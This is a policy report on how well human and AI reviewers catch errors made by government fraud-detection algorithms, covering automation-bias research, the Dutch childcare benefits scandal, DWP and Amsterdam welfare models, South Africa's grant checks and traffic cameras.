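Many governments allow the use of an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents on such oversight, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that staff be free to depart from its advice, and others demand "meaningful" oversight without defining it. (The legal test for meaningful involvement has developed since then.)

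Green argues that people are bad at reviewing algorithms' advice. They accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and an explanation of an algorithm's output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. London police officers who checked alerts from a live face-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment tools, frequently to detain defendants whom the tools had recommended releasing. Their discretion also introduced bias, because they tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

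Green also argues that an oversight rule can make a bad system look acceptable. If officials don't trust an algorithm to decide alone, they should improve it or stop using it, because adding a person who is unlikely to catch its mistakes doesn't solve the problem. The rule also lets an agency blame a wrong decision on the employee who approved it, even though managers chose the software and decided how staff would use it. Green would require agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, for public review, before they use the algorithm.

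HMRC's case fits the second argument well, since HMRC could truthfully tell auditors that staff had made every suspension. The first argument is weaker for fraud detection than for criminal justice, because a benefits official can often check a payslip, while a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. His demand for evidence applies in either case, because an agency that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know whether they catch errors.

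### Experiments on automation bias

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned pilots. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) compared how the same people behaved before and after they had a decision aid, and randomly varied whether the aid's advice was correct. This helps distinguish people who were misled by the advice from those who would have made the mistake anyway.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) continued this work by comparing the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. Members of the public followed incorrect advice in 143 of 1,592 trials, or 9.0%, while cadets did so in 3.9%. The difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If the 1,592 trials include some with correct advice, the public followed more than 9% of the incorrect advice. The academy both selects and trains its cadets, so the comparison can't show that training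 would make benefits staff more careful.

The setting of an experiment seems to strongly affect whether people show automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where specialists did a task from their own job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Fraud investigators may therefore be less prone to it, although an investigator who has to close a fixed number of cases each day may work more like the online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly.

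What reviewers are shown also affects their accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how well people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI assistant, and analysed cases in which the assistant was not very confident. People who saw search results and the evidence the assistant had found, but not its verdict, were 79.3% accurate on cases it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without the assistant. On cases it had judged wrongly, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a significant difference. Showing people the verdict as well helped them when it was right but misled them when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall. DWP's practice of hiding the risk rating from staff who check Universal Credit advances is consistent with this result, provided that they receive the evidence.

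People can also be too sceptical of AI accusations. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this error in its title. In fraud detection the error would be costly, because a reviewer who distrusts every accusation protects innocent claimants but also lets fraud through.

### A weak reviewer in numbers

In the example of one million claims, the software raises 28,800 flags, of which 9,000 are correct and 19,800 wrong. Suppose the reviewers clear half of the wrong flags and a tenth of the correct ones. That leaves 9,900 wrong flags and 8,100 correct ones, so 55% of the remaining flags are still wrong. At 30 minutes a case, the review takes 14,400 hours, which is a year's work for nine people at 1,600 hours each.

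The review takes only about an hour and a half of staff time for each innocent person it clears, but it doesn't prevent enough wrongful stops to justify stopping payments. If a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud, 9,900 wrongful stops do as much harm as 39,600 missed frauds. The agency prevents only 8,100 frauds, so it would do less harm by ignoring the flags altogether.

The weak reviewers would still look independent. They reject 10,800 of the 28,800 flags, or 37.5%, and an agency could cite that figure as proof that its staff don't just approve whatever the computer produces. Green points out that developers and managers of risk-assessment tools already cite overrides as evidence of a safeguard.

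### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed cases before the benefits office made its formal decision, but many families still suffered serious harm. The office, part of the tax authority, helps parents pay for formal childcare. About 583,000 households receive this benefit, according to the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

From 2013 to 2019, the office ran a risk classification model every month on draft decisions about childcare and rent benefits, shortly before payment. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored applications for the risk of inaccuracy, which is much broader than fraud because a parent can enter the wrong number of childcare hours by mistake. The office sent high-scoring applications to staff for manual handling, except for some, such as those in which nothing had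 changed. The model never determined whether a family was entitled to the money.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data-protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unnecessary and discriminatory.

Dutch officials had to review childcare benefit cases that a model had scored as high risk, but did not learn why the scores were high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). A reviewer who knows that software flagged a conflict between two wage figures can ask for a payslip. The Dutch officials knew only that something might be wrong, so they had to search the whole file. Someone who searches a file because of a high risk score will often find a problem, such as a missing receipt, and may take it as confirmation that the score was right.

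For years, the office demanded back a whole year's childcare benefit if parents could not show that they had paid their full share of the costs. An official could therefore be right about a small gap in the paperwork and still impose a debt far out of proportion to it. The review itself also did harm, because the office withheld payment until an official had dealt with the case, while the family still had to pay for childcare.

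Investigations by Dutch officials could lead to suspended benefits and heavy fines. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers of fraud, according to the digital-rights network EDRi in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*. Some of those accused could not pay their rent and lost their homes. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

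The number of victims can't be used to calculate the model's error rate, because the office also selected families for investigation in other ways. It is also unclear how much the officials' decisions affected later scores. Amnesty International says the model learned from experience and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. If it learned from the officials' findings, each family they treated too harshly would have raised the risk scores of similar families.

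### Reviewing benefit claims in Britain and America

DWP's trial of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Reviews also leaves the decision to staff. According to IBTimes UK, DWP's most senior official, Dame Sarah Healey, said the model was meant to help staff decide which cases to look at first. The Administrative Fairness Lab objects that many claimants already go through an intrusive review unnecessarily, since only 21% of reviews identify a payment error. It adds that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

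DWP replied that Targeted Case Reviews had saved £1.7 billion, and that decisions "will always be made by a DWP member of staff". Neither point answers the criticism. The savings come from claims with errors and don't reflect how many other people DWP reviews, and having an official make the final decision doesn't spare the other 79% of those reviewed. But a review that finds nothing is not a wrongful decision. If payments continue during the review, the claimant loses time and may worry, but loses no money. The 21% also describes the review programme, not the new model, which might select claims better. Healey said DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

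DWP keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that fraudsters can't evade them. That is a reason to withhold the criteria from claimants, but the Dutch case shows the danger of withholding them from reviewers too. Reviewers need to know which fact to check, even if they don't see the risk score.

From October 2027, a US state will have to pay part of the cost of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal food-assistance scheme, if its payment error rate is 6% or more. This rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated a system in which a language model reads the case file before the first payment and flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that a caseworker typed incorrectly. An experienced staff member then checks each flag.

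When the simulation combined these flags with a statistical risk score, 26 of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6% fell below it. Reviewing cases by risk score alone brought 25 below 6%, but typically took about seven times as much staff time. The language model's flags alone brought only 19 below 6%, because such a model can't detect a job that the applicant never mentioned.

These results assume that the language model flags 80% of the errors it could detect, that 80% of its flags are correct, and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they check, at five minutes per flag. At these rates, reviewers who check every flag would correct 64% of the detectable errors. Chohlas-Wood tested other values and found that the combined method usually remained cheaper, but says it is still an open question whether AI can find these errors reliably enough.

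The simulation also can't show whether reviewers prevent wrongful decisions, because it assumes that they do. In the simulation, a wrong flag takes five minutes of a reviewer's time but never leads the reviewer to change a correct payment. Real reviewers with automation bias would sometimes change a correct payment, and others would ask the household for more documents, which would delay its food assistance.

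### Can a second AI model replace the reviewer?

If a language model could check the flags, the agency would not need the 14,400 hours of staff time. Language models already look promising for comparing names. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared them with the conventional software banks use to check customers against sanctions lists. Conventional "fuzzy" matching mostly measures how similar the spelling is. A language model can also recognise that "Int'l" means "International" and that two similar street names are different streets. On average, the larger language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and detected 11% more of the true matches.

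Half of the 2,756 pairs of names or addresses in the test were true matches, a far larger share than in real payments. Another language model had helped write the difficult pairs. The language models were also more than 10,000 times slower than the conventional software, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for pairs on which that software gives an uncertain result.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) gave a language-model agent 60 simulated mobile payments that a conventional classifier was unsure about, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' links to other accounts, and similar past payments. It then answered "fraud" or "not fraud", or passed the case to a person. The agent got 39 of the 60 right (65.0%), while the classifier alone got 43 right (71.7%).

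The agent overruled the classifier eight times, each time clearing a payment flagged as fraudulent. Two of these payments were legitimate and six were fraudulent. The agent cleared one payment because it resembled a legitimate one in the training data, despite noting that the receiving account had taken money from nine different senders. It often gave a coherent reason for its wrong decisions, and it never passed a case to a person. The sample is small, and the agent used Llama 3.3, a 2024 model that newer ones have long surpassed. The difference of four cases could easily be due to chance, but the experiment gives no reason to believe that the agent improved on the classifier.

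Requiring the model to cite its evidence helps, but only to a point. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system that sorts artificial money-laundering alerts and must support its reasoning with documents from the case. It did better than a language model working alone, and 98% of its citations were valid, but its F1 score for deciding which alerts needed further investigation was only 0.62. A reviewer who checked only the citations would therefore have missed many wrong decisions.

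Evidence from live systems is scarce. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None clearly reported the time or cost per decision, or whether the model's stated confidence matched how often it was right.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) is one exception to the lack of live tests. It describes a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. A language model writes an explanation of each alert for three analysts, who still investigate the accounts. In the first month, the analysts judged over 89% of alerts worthwhile, up from 61% under the old rules. Most of this improvement probably comes from better detection, but some may come from the explanations, because an analyst who reads a persuasive case against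 a customer may be more likely to call the alert worthwhile.

### Why AI models make the same mistakes

A second model removes few errors if it fails on the same cases as the first, a problem called correlated errors. Suppose two models each uphold a share *e* of the wrong flags, and the agency acts only when both uphold a flag. If *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

share of wrong flags upheld by both = *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

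If each model upholds 20% of the 19,800 wrong flags, one model alone leaves 3,960 innocent people facing action. Adding a second model reduces this to 792 if the two models' mistakes are independent (*ρ* = 0), but only to about 2,690 if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.6.

Language models seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did the more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Buying the second model from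 another supplier therefore gives only limited protection.

Using more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but wrong answers sometimes won the vote.

These figures don't carry over directly to fraud detection. A multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, but a fraud-or-not verdict has only one, so two models that are both wrong will always agree. The agency needs to know how often the second model is wrong about the flags that the first got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) provides closer evidence, from two kinds of AI system that grade work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident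 errors of a specialised grading model, and combining the two kinds helped only slightly.

### What a useful review needs

A reviewer, whether a person or a model, needs information that the first system did not have. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on short financial reports, each with one planted wrong figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors without access to the companies' accounts, 32% when it could look up one item in them, 48% with three lookups, and all of them with nine. The experiment used one model and 25 faulty reports for each number of lookups, so it does not show how well people would do. But people can't tell from a report alone that a plausible figure is wrong either. HMRC's temporary staff had the same problem when they had only the travel match.

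Getting new information takes time. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes to check a household's income, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. At five minutes each, reviewing the 28,800 flags would take 2,400 hours instead of 14,400. But five minutes isn't enough to phone an employer and wait for them to find an old payslip. The official may spend little time on such a case, but it can stay open for weeks while the claimant still needs her payments.

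Reviewers also need the authority to reject a flag without fear of the consequences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system should not harm a reviewer's career where managers measure how many cases staff process. Such a penalty can be hard to notice. If approving a flag takes two minutes and rejecting it takes 20, a daily target penalizes rejection even though no manager has asked for approvals. CSG's proposal that Michigan examiners get a manager's approval when they disagreed with the software would have had a similar effect.

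Finally, the agency has to measure how accurate its reviewers are. It can mix cases with known answers into their normal work without telling them which ones, then count how many wrong flags and how many correct flags they clear. It needs both numbers because staff who cleared 37.5% of flags at random would clear as many as the weak reviewers in the example, but 69% of the remaining flags would still be wrong. The agency needs about 400 test cases in which the claimant is known to be innocent to estimate, within five percentage points, the share of wrong flags that reviewers clear. With only 40, the margin of error is about 15 points, too wide to distinguish a reviewer who clears 50% of wrong flags from one who clears 60%.

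## How can errors be measured when nobody checks the flags?

When a system acts on its own flags, the agency has no reviewers to test with cases whose answers it already knows. The system's case records are also little help in measuring errors. If software issues a penalty and the claimant doesn't contest it, the agency closes the case and usually counts the money as fraud prevented. The file looks the same whether the claimant was guilty, never opened the letter or couldn't find a payslip from five years ago.

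Suppose an agency's software penalises 1,000 people, 300 of them innocent, and 120 of the innocent people win appeals. If nobody else wins, the agency can report 880 confirmed frauds, an apparent success rate of 88%. The true rate is 70%, because the 880 include 180 innocent people who lost their appeals or never appealed.

### Why appeals give the wrong error rate

The reversal rate depends on who appeals and who can prove their case, as well as on how many penalties are wrong. Let *w* be the wrong share of penalties, *a* the share of innocent people who appeal, *b* the share of guilty people who appeal, and *s* the share of innocent appellants who win. If guilty people never win, then:

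reversal rate = *was* / [*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*]

In every row of this table, 300 of the 1,000 penalties are wrong, so the true wrong share is 30%.

| Situation | Innocent people who appeal | Guilty people who appeal | Appeals won | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people appeal more readily | 120 | 35 | 120 | 77% |
| The same, but half the innocent appellants lack documents | 120 | 35 | 60 | 39% |
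| Guilty people appeal more readily | 30 | 140 | 30 | 18% |

An agency could therefore lower its reversal rate without correcting any mistakes, for instance by asking appellants for older payslips. Complaint numbers, which HMRC cited to defend its child benefit checks, are no more reliable. Michigan avoided the problem by re-examining the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but only after they had caused harm.

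### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant for people with little or no income during the Covid-19 pandemic. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) has applicants' bank accounts checked automatically and rejects people who appear to receive too much money. According to the news site Context, the Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation that has challenged the grant's rules in court, says the check treats every incoming payment as income, including loans, child maintenance and money held for someone else.

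Brenda Mtshali, a widow with six children, sells tomatoes in Soweto. SASSA rejected her applications more than six times with the automated message "means income source identified", according to TimesLIVE's *Welfare algorithm is excluding too many of SA’s poor, activists argue* (2025). The message didn't identify the payment, so she couldn't easily explain it.

The Institute for Economic Justice found that 54% of exclusions based on bank checks were erroneous, its researcher Kelle Howson said in a webinar reported by Business Day. The figure probably comes from the survey of 900 excluded people in the institute's *Understanding the systemic barriers to social assistance*. In a presentation of its research, the institute (2026) compared SASSA's stated reason for rejecting each respondent with its own assessment of that person's circumstances. This method can detect errors that appeals miss,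 because it includes people who never appealed.

However, all 900 lived below a poverty line, according to a briefing by UBIC (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a basic income, so they were not a random sample of rejected applicants. The survey left out rejected applicants above that line, and the bank check was probably right about most of them. If they made up 40% of all bank-based rejections and were all correctly rejected, the share of wrong rejections would fall from 54% to 32%.

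UBIC and Context report another of the survey's results with different denominators. UBIC reports that 90% of all exclusions were erroneous, whereas Context reports that 89.7% of eligible respondents didn't receive the grant. Context's figure is a poor guide to eligible South Africans in general, because respondents were sought out for having been excluded. National totals are a better guide. About 8 million people were approved after the new means test began, and an estimated 17 to 18 million were eligible. Even if everyone approved was eligible, between 53% and 56% of eligible people went without the grant.

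Some of them were not rejected by the bank check because they had not applied. Non-applicants made up a quarter of the respondents who had never received the grant in its current form, and on average 70% of these non-applicants were eligible in any given month. Some didn't know how to apply or had no device to apply on. Others thought they qualified but expected a rejection. An audit of SASSA's decisions would not find these people, because SASSA never made a decision about them.

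In the court case, the Department of Social Development defended the check as "one of the most effective and accurate mechanisms" for establishing an applicant's means, according to Daily Maverick (2026). That may be true compared with other methods, but even the best available check could be wrong about half the people it rejects.

Finance minister Enoch Godongwana said in February 2026 that better identity and income checks had led SASSA to terminate nearly 35,000 grants as "incorrect or fraudulent". Howson disputes that such cancellations reveal much fraud. She said SASSA had cancelled 70,000 grants in the 2025/26 financial year, the vast majority because beneficiaries had not completed a review. Some couldn't afford the transport, and others never received the notice. But a missed review can also be a sign of fraud, because corrupt officials have invented beneficiaries to collect their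 grants, and nobody attends the reviews for them. SASSA would have to trace a random sample of the 70,000 to estimate how many were eligible.

The institute's own fraud statistics have a similar weakness. It found that about 75% of the grant-fraud cases reported between 2014 and 2025 involved officials, employees or contractors, according to GroundUp's *Most social grant fraud involves officials, not beneficiaries, report says*. This is good evidence that insiders steal from the system, but it doesn't show their share of all fraud, because investigators may detect or report insider fraud at a different rate from other fraud.

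### Training on past accusations

Unreliable records do more harm when developers train a model on them. If an agency treats an unanswered letter as proof of fraud, people who move often will have more fraud findings because they miss more letters. A model trained on these findings will give them higher scores and flag more of them. More of them will then miss letters about the flags, and the next version of the model will have even more apparent evidence against them.

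The model can also be wrong even when every fraud finding is correct. Suppose two towns each have 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Investigators check a random 40% of claims in the first town and 10% in the second, and find 80 and 20 frauds. If the agency labels all the other claims as legitimate, fraud looks four times as common in the first town. The agency then uses the model to send more investigators there, and they find more fraud, which seems to confirm the model's predictions.

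Training only on the claims that investigators checked would solve the problem in this example, because 2% of the checked claims in each town were fraudulent. But this works only because the investigators chose claims at random within each town. Once the model chooses which claims to check, the agency learns almost nothing about people with low scores.

According to DWP, its model for Universal Credit advances learns from the outcomes of past requests. It therefore depends on officials having refused the right people. DWP reduces the risk from past mistakes by mixing in control cases, a random sample of requests rated low-risk, which can reveal fraud that the model missed.

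### Auditing a random sample

An agency can measure its errors by properly investigating a random sample of flags. It starts with a complete list of the flags from a given period, including closed cases and cases where the claimant never replied. A computer then draws the sample, so managers can't leave out awkward cases.

The investigators should not see the software's score, and preferably should not know whether the software flagged the case. Like any reviewer, they also need evidence that the software didn't have, such as weekly pay records from the employer. They should record each person as eligible, ineligible or unresolved, without treating a person's failure to reply as an admission. Payments should continue during the audit, because its purpose is to test the software.

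Suppose the investigators examine *n* = 400 flags and find 60 wrong. The estimated wrong share *w* is 60/400, or 15%. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is:

*w* ± 1.96 × √[*w*(1 − *w*) / *n*]

This gives 15% plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, or 11.5% to 18.5%. If the agency raised 10,000 flags, between about 1,150 and 1,850 of them were wrong. The margin depends mainly on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of flags, so a large agency needs only slightly more test cases than a small one. An agency would need about 1,600 cases to halve the margin.

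Unresolved cases can add more uncertainty than sampling does. If investigators checked a sample of 400 flags, found 60 wrong and could not resolve another 40, the share of wrong flags in the sample could be anywhere from 15% to 25%. A larger sample wouldn't narrow this range, so the agency would do better to spend the money on trying to resolve the 40 cases.

Auditing flags doesn't reveal how much fraud the software misses, so the agency also needs to check a random sample of unflagged cases. This sample has to be much larger than the sample of flags because fraud is rare among unflagged cases. In the example of one million claims, the software catches 9,000 frauds and misses 1,000 among 971,200 unflagged claims. A sample of 400 unflagged claims would most likely contain no fraud. When a sample contains none, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3 divided by the sample size, which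 here is 0.75%, or almost 7,300 missed frauds. The software's recall could then be anywhere from 55% to nearly 100%. A sample of 10,000 with ten frauds would narrow that range to between about 83% and 95%.

DWP's annual random checks are on this scale, and the benefits it has sampled account for 91% of its 2025–26 benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP uses these samples to estimate how much it pays wrongly, not how often a particular system flags the wrong person.

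The auditors' report also shows why an outsider should check how the agency classifies errors. When claimants wrongly declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes classifies this as claimant error, although its own records show what they receive. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that these are official errors. DWP estimates that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 because it failed to consider such income.

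DWP has no formal programme of random checks for advances. Schofield (2025), then its most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department therefore could not give precise fraud figures. The department estimates that fraud cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, a range too wide to show what share the model catches. Over three years, staff refused about 7,000 requests that the model identified, which directly saved less than £5 million.

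DWP could use its random sample of low-risk requests to better estimate how many fraudulent requests the model misses. It combines this sample with an equal number of high-risk requests and reports that fraud is 2.9 times as common among the high-risk requests as in the combined sample. That ratio could not exceed two if both halves counted equally, so DWP presumably weighted each half by its real share of all requests. An estimate of missed fraud would need the same weights and enough cases.

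### How one threshold can treat groups differently

An average error rate can conceal large differences between groups. Suppose software scores 1,000 shift workers and 1,000 salaried workers. It flags 100 shift workers and 20 salaried workers, and 20% of the flags in each group are correct. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nobody scoring below the threshold has committed fraud.

In both groups, 80% of flags are wrong. But the software flags 80 of the 980 innocent shift workers, or 8.2%, and only 16 of the 996 innocent salaried workers, or 1.6%. An innocent shift worker is about five times as likely to face an investigation as an innocent salaried worker, even though the threshold is the same for both groups.

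Raising the threshold for shift workers would narrow this gap, but the software would then miss more fraud among them. If fraud is more common in one group than in the other, no adjustment can give a system that makes mistakes the same false-positive rate, recall and share of flags that are wrong in both groups, so the agency has to decide which difference does the most harm.

The audit also needs enough cases from each group. If only 40 of the 400 audited flags concern people over 60, and six are wrong, the estimated error rate for that group is 15%, plus or minus 11 points. The agency can solve this by drawing extra cases from small groups, as long as it weights them correctly in the overall figure.

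### Britain's fairness analyses

DWP first analysed its advances model for such differences in February 2024. It found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its analyses of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

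In July 2025, DWP published results for requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. A value of 2.00 in the table would mean that the model referred people in a group to an official twice as often as people in the comparison group, or that its referrals of that group were correct twice as often. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
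|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure for people aged 66 and over is extreme, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The results for those aged 55 to 65 are more worrying. The model referred them 2.8 times as often, and the referrals were less likely to be correct, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to be wrongly referred. Non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly referred.

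DWP regards a result as good if both likelihoods are above 1 or both are below it. Couples pass this test, but the model may still treat them badly. Referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct as referrals of single claimants. If more than about 21% of the referrals of single claimants were correct, couples were more likely to be wrongly referred, even though the model referred them less often. DWP published only the ratios, which aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

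The analysis can't detect an official's mistake either, because it counts a wrongly refused advance as a correct referral. DWP could measure only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few referred claimants had answered its equality questions. A wrong referral usually did little harm, however. When an official approved a referred request, the median delay was one day.

DWP concluded that concern about discrimination was minimal. It kept using the model but decided to retrain it and repeat the analysis because of the results for age and nationality. The IMA, which monitors EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its own inquiry in August 2026 after DWP's evidence satisfied it that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Leaving nationality out doesn't guarantee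 equal treatment, because other details of a claim can be correlated with nationality.

In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The minister answered that DWP doesn't use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Her answer is consistent with the design of the advances model, in which an official decides whether to pay, but she gave no figures for that model, which has the same risk of error.

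### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its welfare model, Smart Check, more thoroughly. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. The model scored each application using 15 features, none of which explicitly stated gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

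Developers trained the model on past investigations. More than half of these had the label "investigation worthy", whereas the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

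| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False-positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrong share of flags | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. Yet flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often. The city chose to equalise a third measure, the number of wrong flags divided by the number of all applicants in the group. The gap on this measure was only about 30%, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants counted as innocent.

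In the manual process, the city was less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, so the model had not simply copied the caseworkers' bias.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. Before this change, non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. But the gap grew between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, and between full-time parents and other applicants in the false-positive rate.

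From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications, this time with real investigations. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The city also investigated more people but did not find problems in a noticeably higher share of cases. It shelved the project in November 2023.

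Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which is plausible given how common "investigation worthy" cases were in the training data. A higher threshold would have produced fewer wrong flags, but it would not necessarily have removed the new differences between groups.

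## How do other automated enforcement systems compare?

Amsterdam had to reinvestigate welfare applications to find out which of its model's flags were wrong, while a traffic camera's flag can often be checked by looking at the photo. Banks, online platforms and universities also use software to flag people for breaking laws or rules. These systems differ in who checks the flags, how long mistakes last and whether anyone ever finds out if a flag was correct.

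### Traffic cameras

Queensland's roadside cameras photograph the number plate and front seats of every passing vehicle, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Software checks the images for drivers using a phone and people without a seat belt. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the software made 208.4 million assessments in 2024, with some photos assessed more than once because it checks for both offences. Staff at the company that runs the cameras reviewed 2.7 million of these assessments and passed 137,000 to the Queensland Revenue Office. Two officials there assess each case, and the office issued 114,000 fines.

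So 96% of the flags led to no fine. If the state had fined everyone the software flagged, it would have issued almost 24 times as many fines. Officials also rejected 17% of the cases that the company's staff had approved, or about 23,000.

*Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) reports that Victoria's cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles between July 2023 and September 2025, and that police issued 188,493 fines. For every 1,000 vehicles, the software passed 147 images to the contractor's staff, the staff passed seven to the police, and the police issued six fines. Again, about 96% of the software's flags did not lead to a fine.

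One employee first looks at each flagged image, and a team leader checks that the camera was in the right place. Two more employees then judge the image independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides or sends the case to the police, who have the final say on every fine. Staff may reject an image when they are unsure, because a wallet in a driver's hand can look like a phone, so some of the rejected flags were probably correct.

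The Victorian Auditor-General's Office judged that this process works well, but it did not report what share of the fines were wrong. It also found that the responsible department accepts some of the contractor's performance figures without verifying them. For more than a year, the department could not be certain which version of the software the cameras were running.

Western Australia issued more than 53,000 seat-belt fines after introducing enforcement cameras, and drivers challenged 3,381 of them between 8 October and 17 April, 4X4 Australia reports. The transport department withdrew 2,043, which is 60% of the challenged fines and about 4% of all fines issued. Both percentages may differ from the true error rate, because some drivers may have paid wrong fines without challenging them and the department may have withdrawn some correct fines out of leniency.

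Speeding accounted for over 251,000 of the 322,762 offences that Victoria's road cameras recorded from April to June 2025, according to the Premier of Victoria's *More Victorian Drivers Doing The Right Thing* (2026). A single photo doesn't show how fast a car was going, but further images can reveal a wrong measurement. In 2012, The Baltimore Sun reported that Baltimore had fined a man for driving at 38 miles per hour when the camera's video showed his car standing at a red light. A consultant's audit that year found an error rate of about 10% among the tickets it examined. The city kept the audit secret until the newspaper obtained it in 2014.

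Other errors cannot be seen in the photograph. In December 2025, National Highways, which runs England's motorways, admitted that cameras had wrongly registered about 2,650 speeding offences since 2021, out of more than six million activations. The cameras measured the speeds correctly, but a delay of about ten seconds between the cameras and the roadside signs meant that some drivers were judged against a limit the signs were not displaying.

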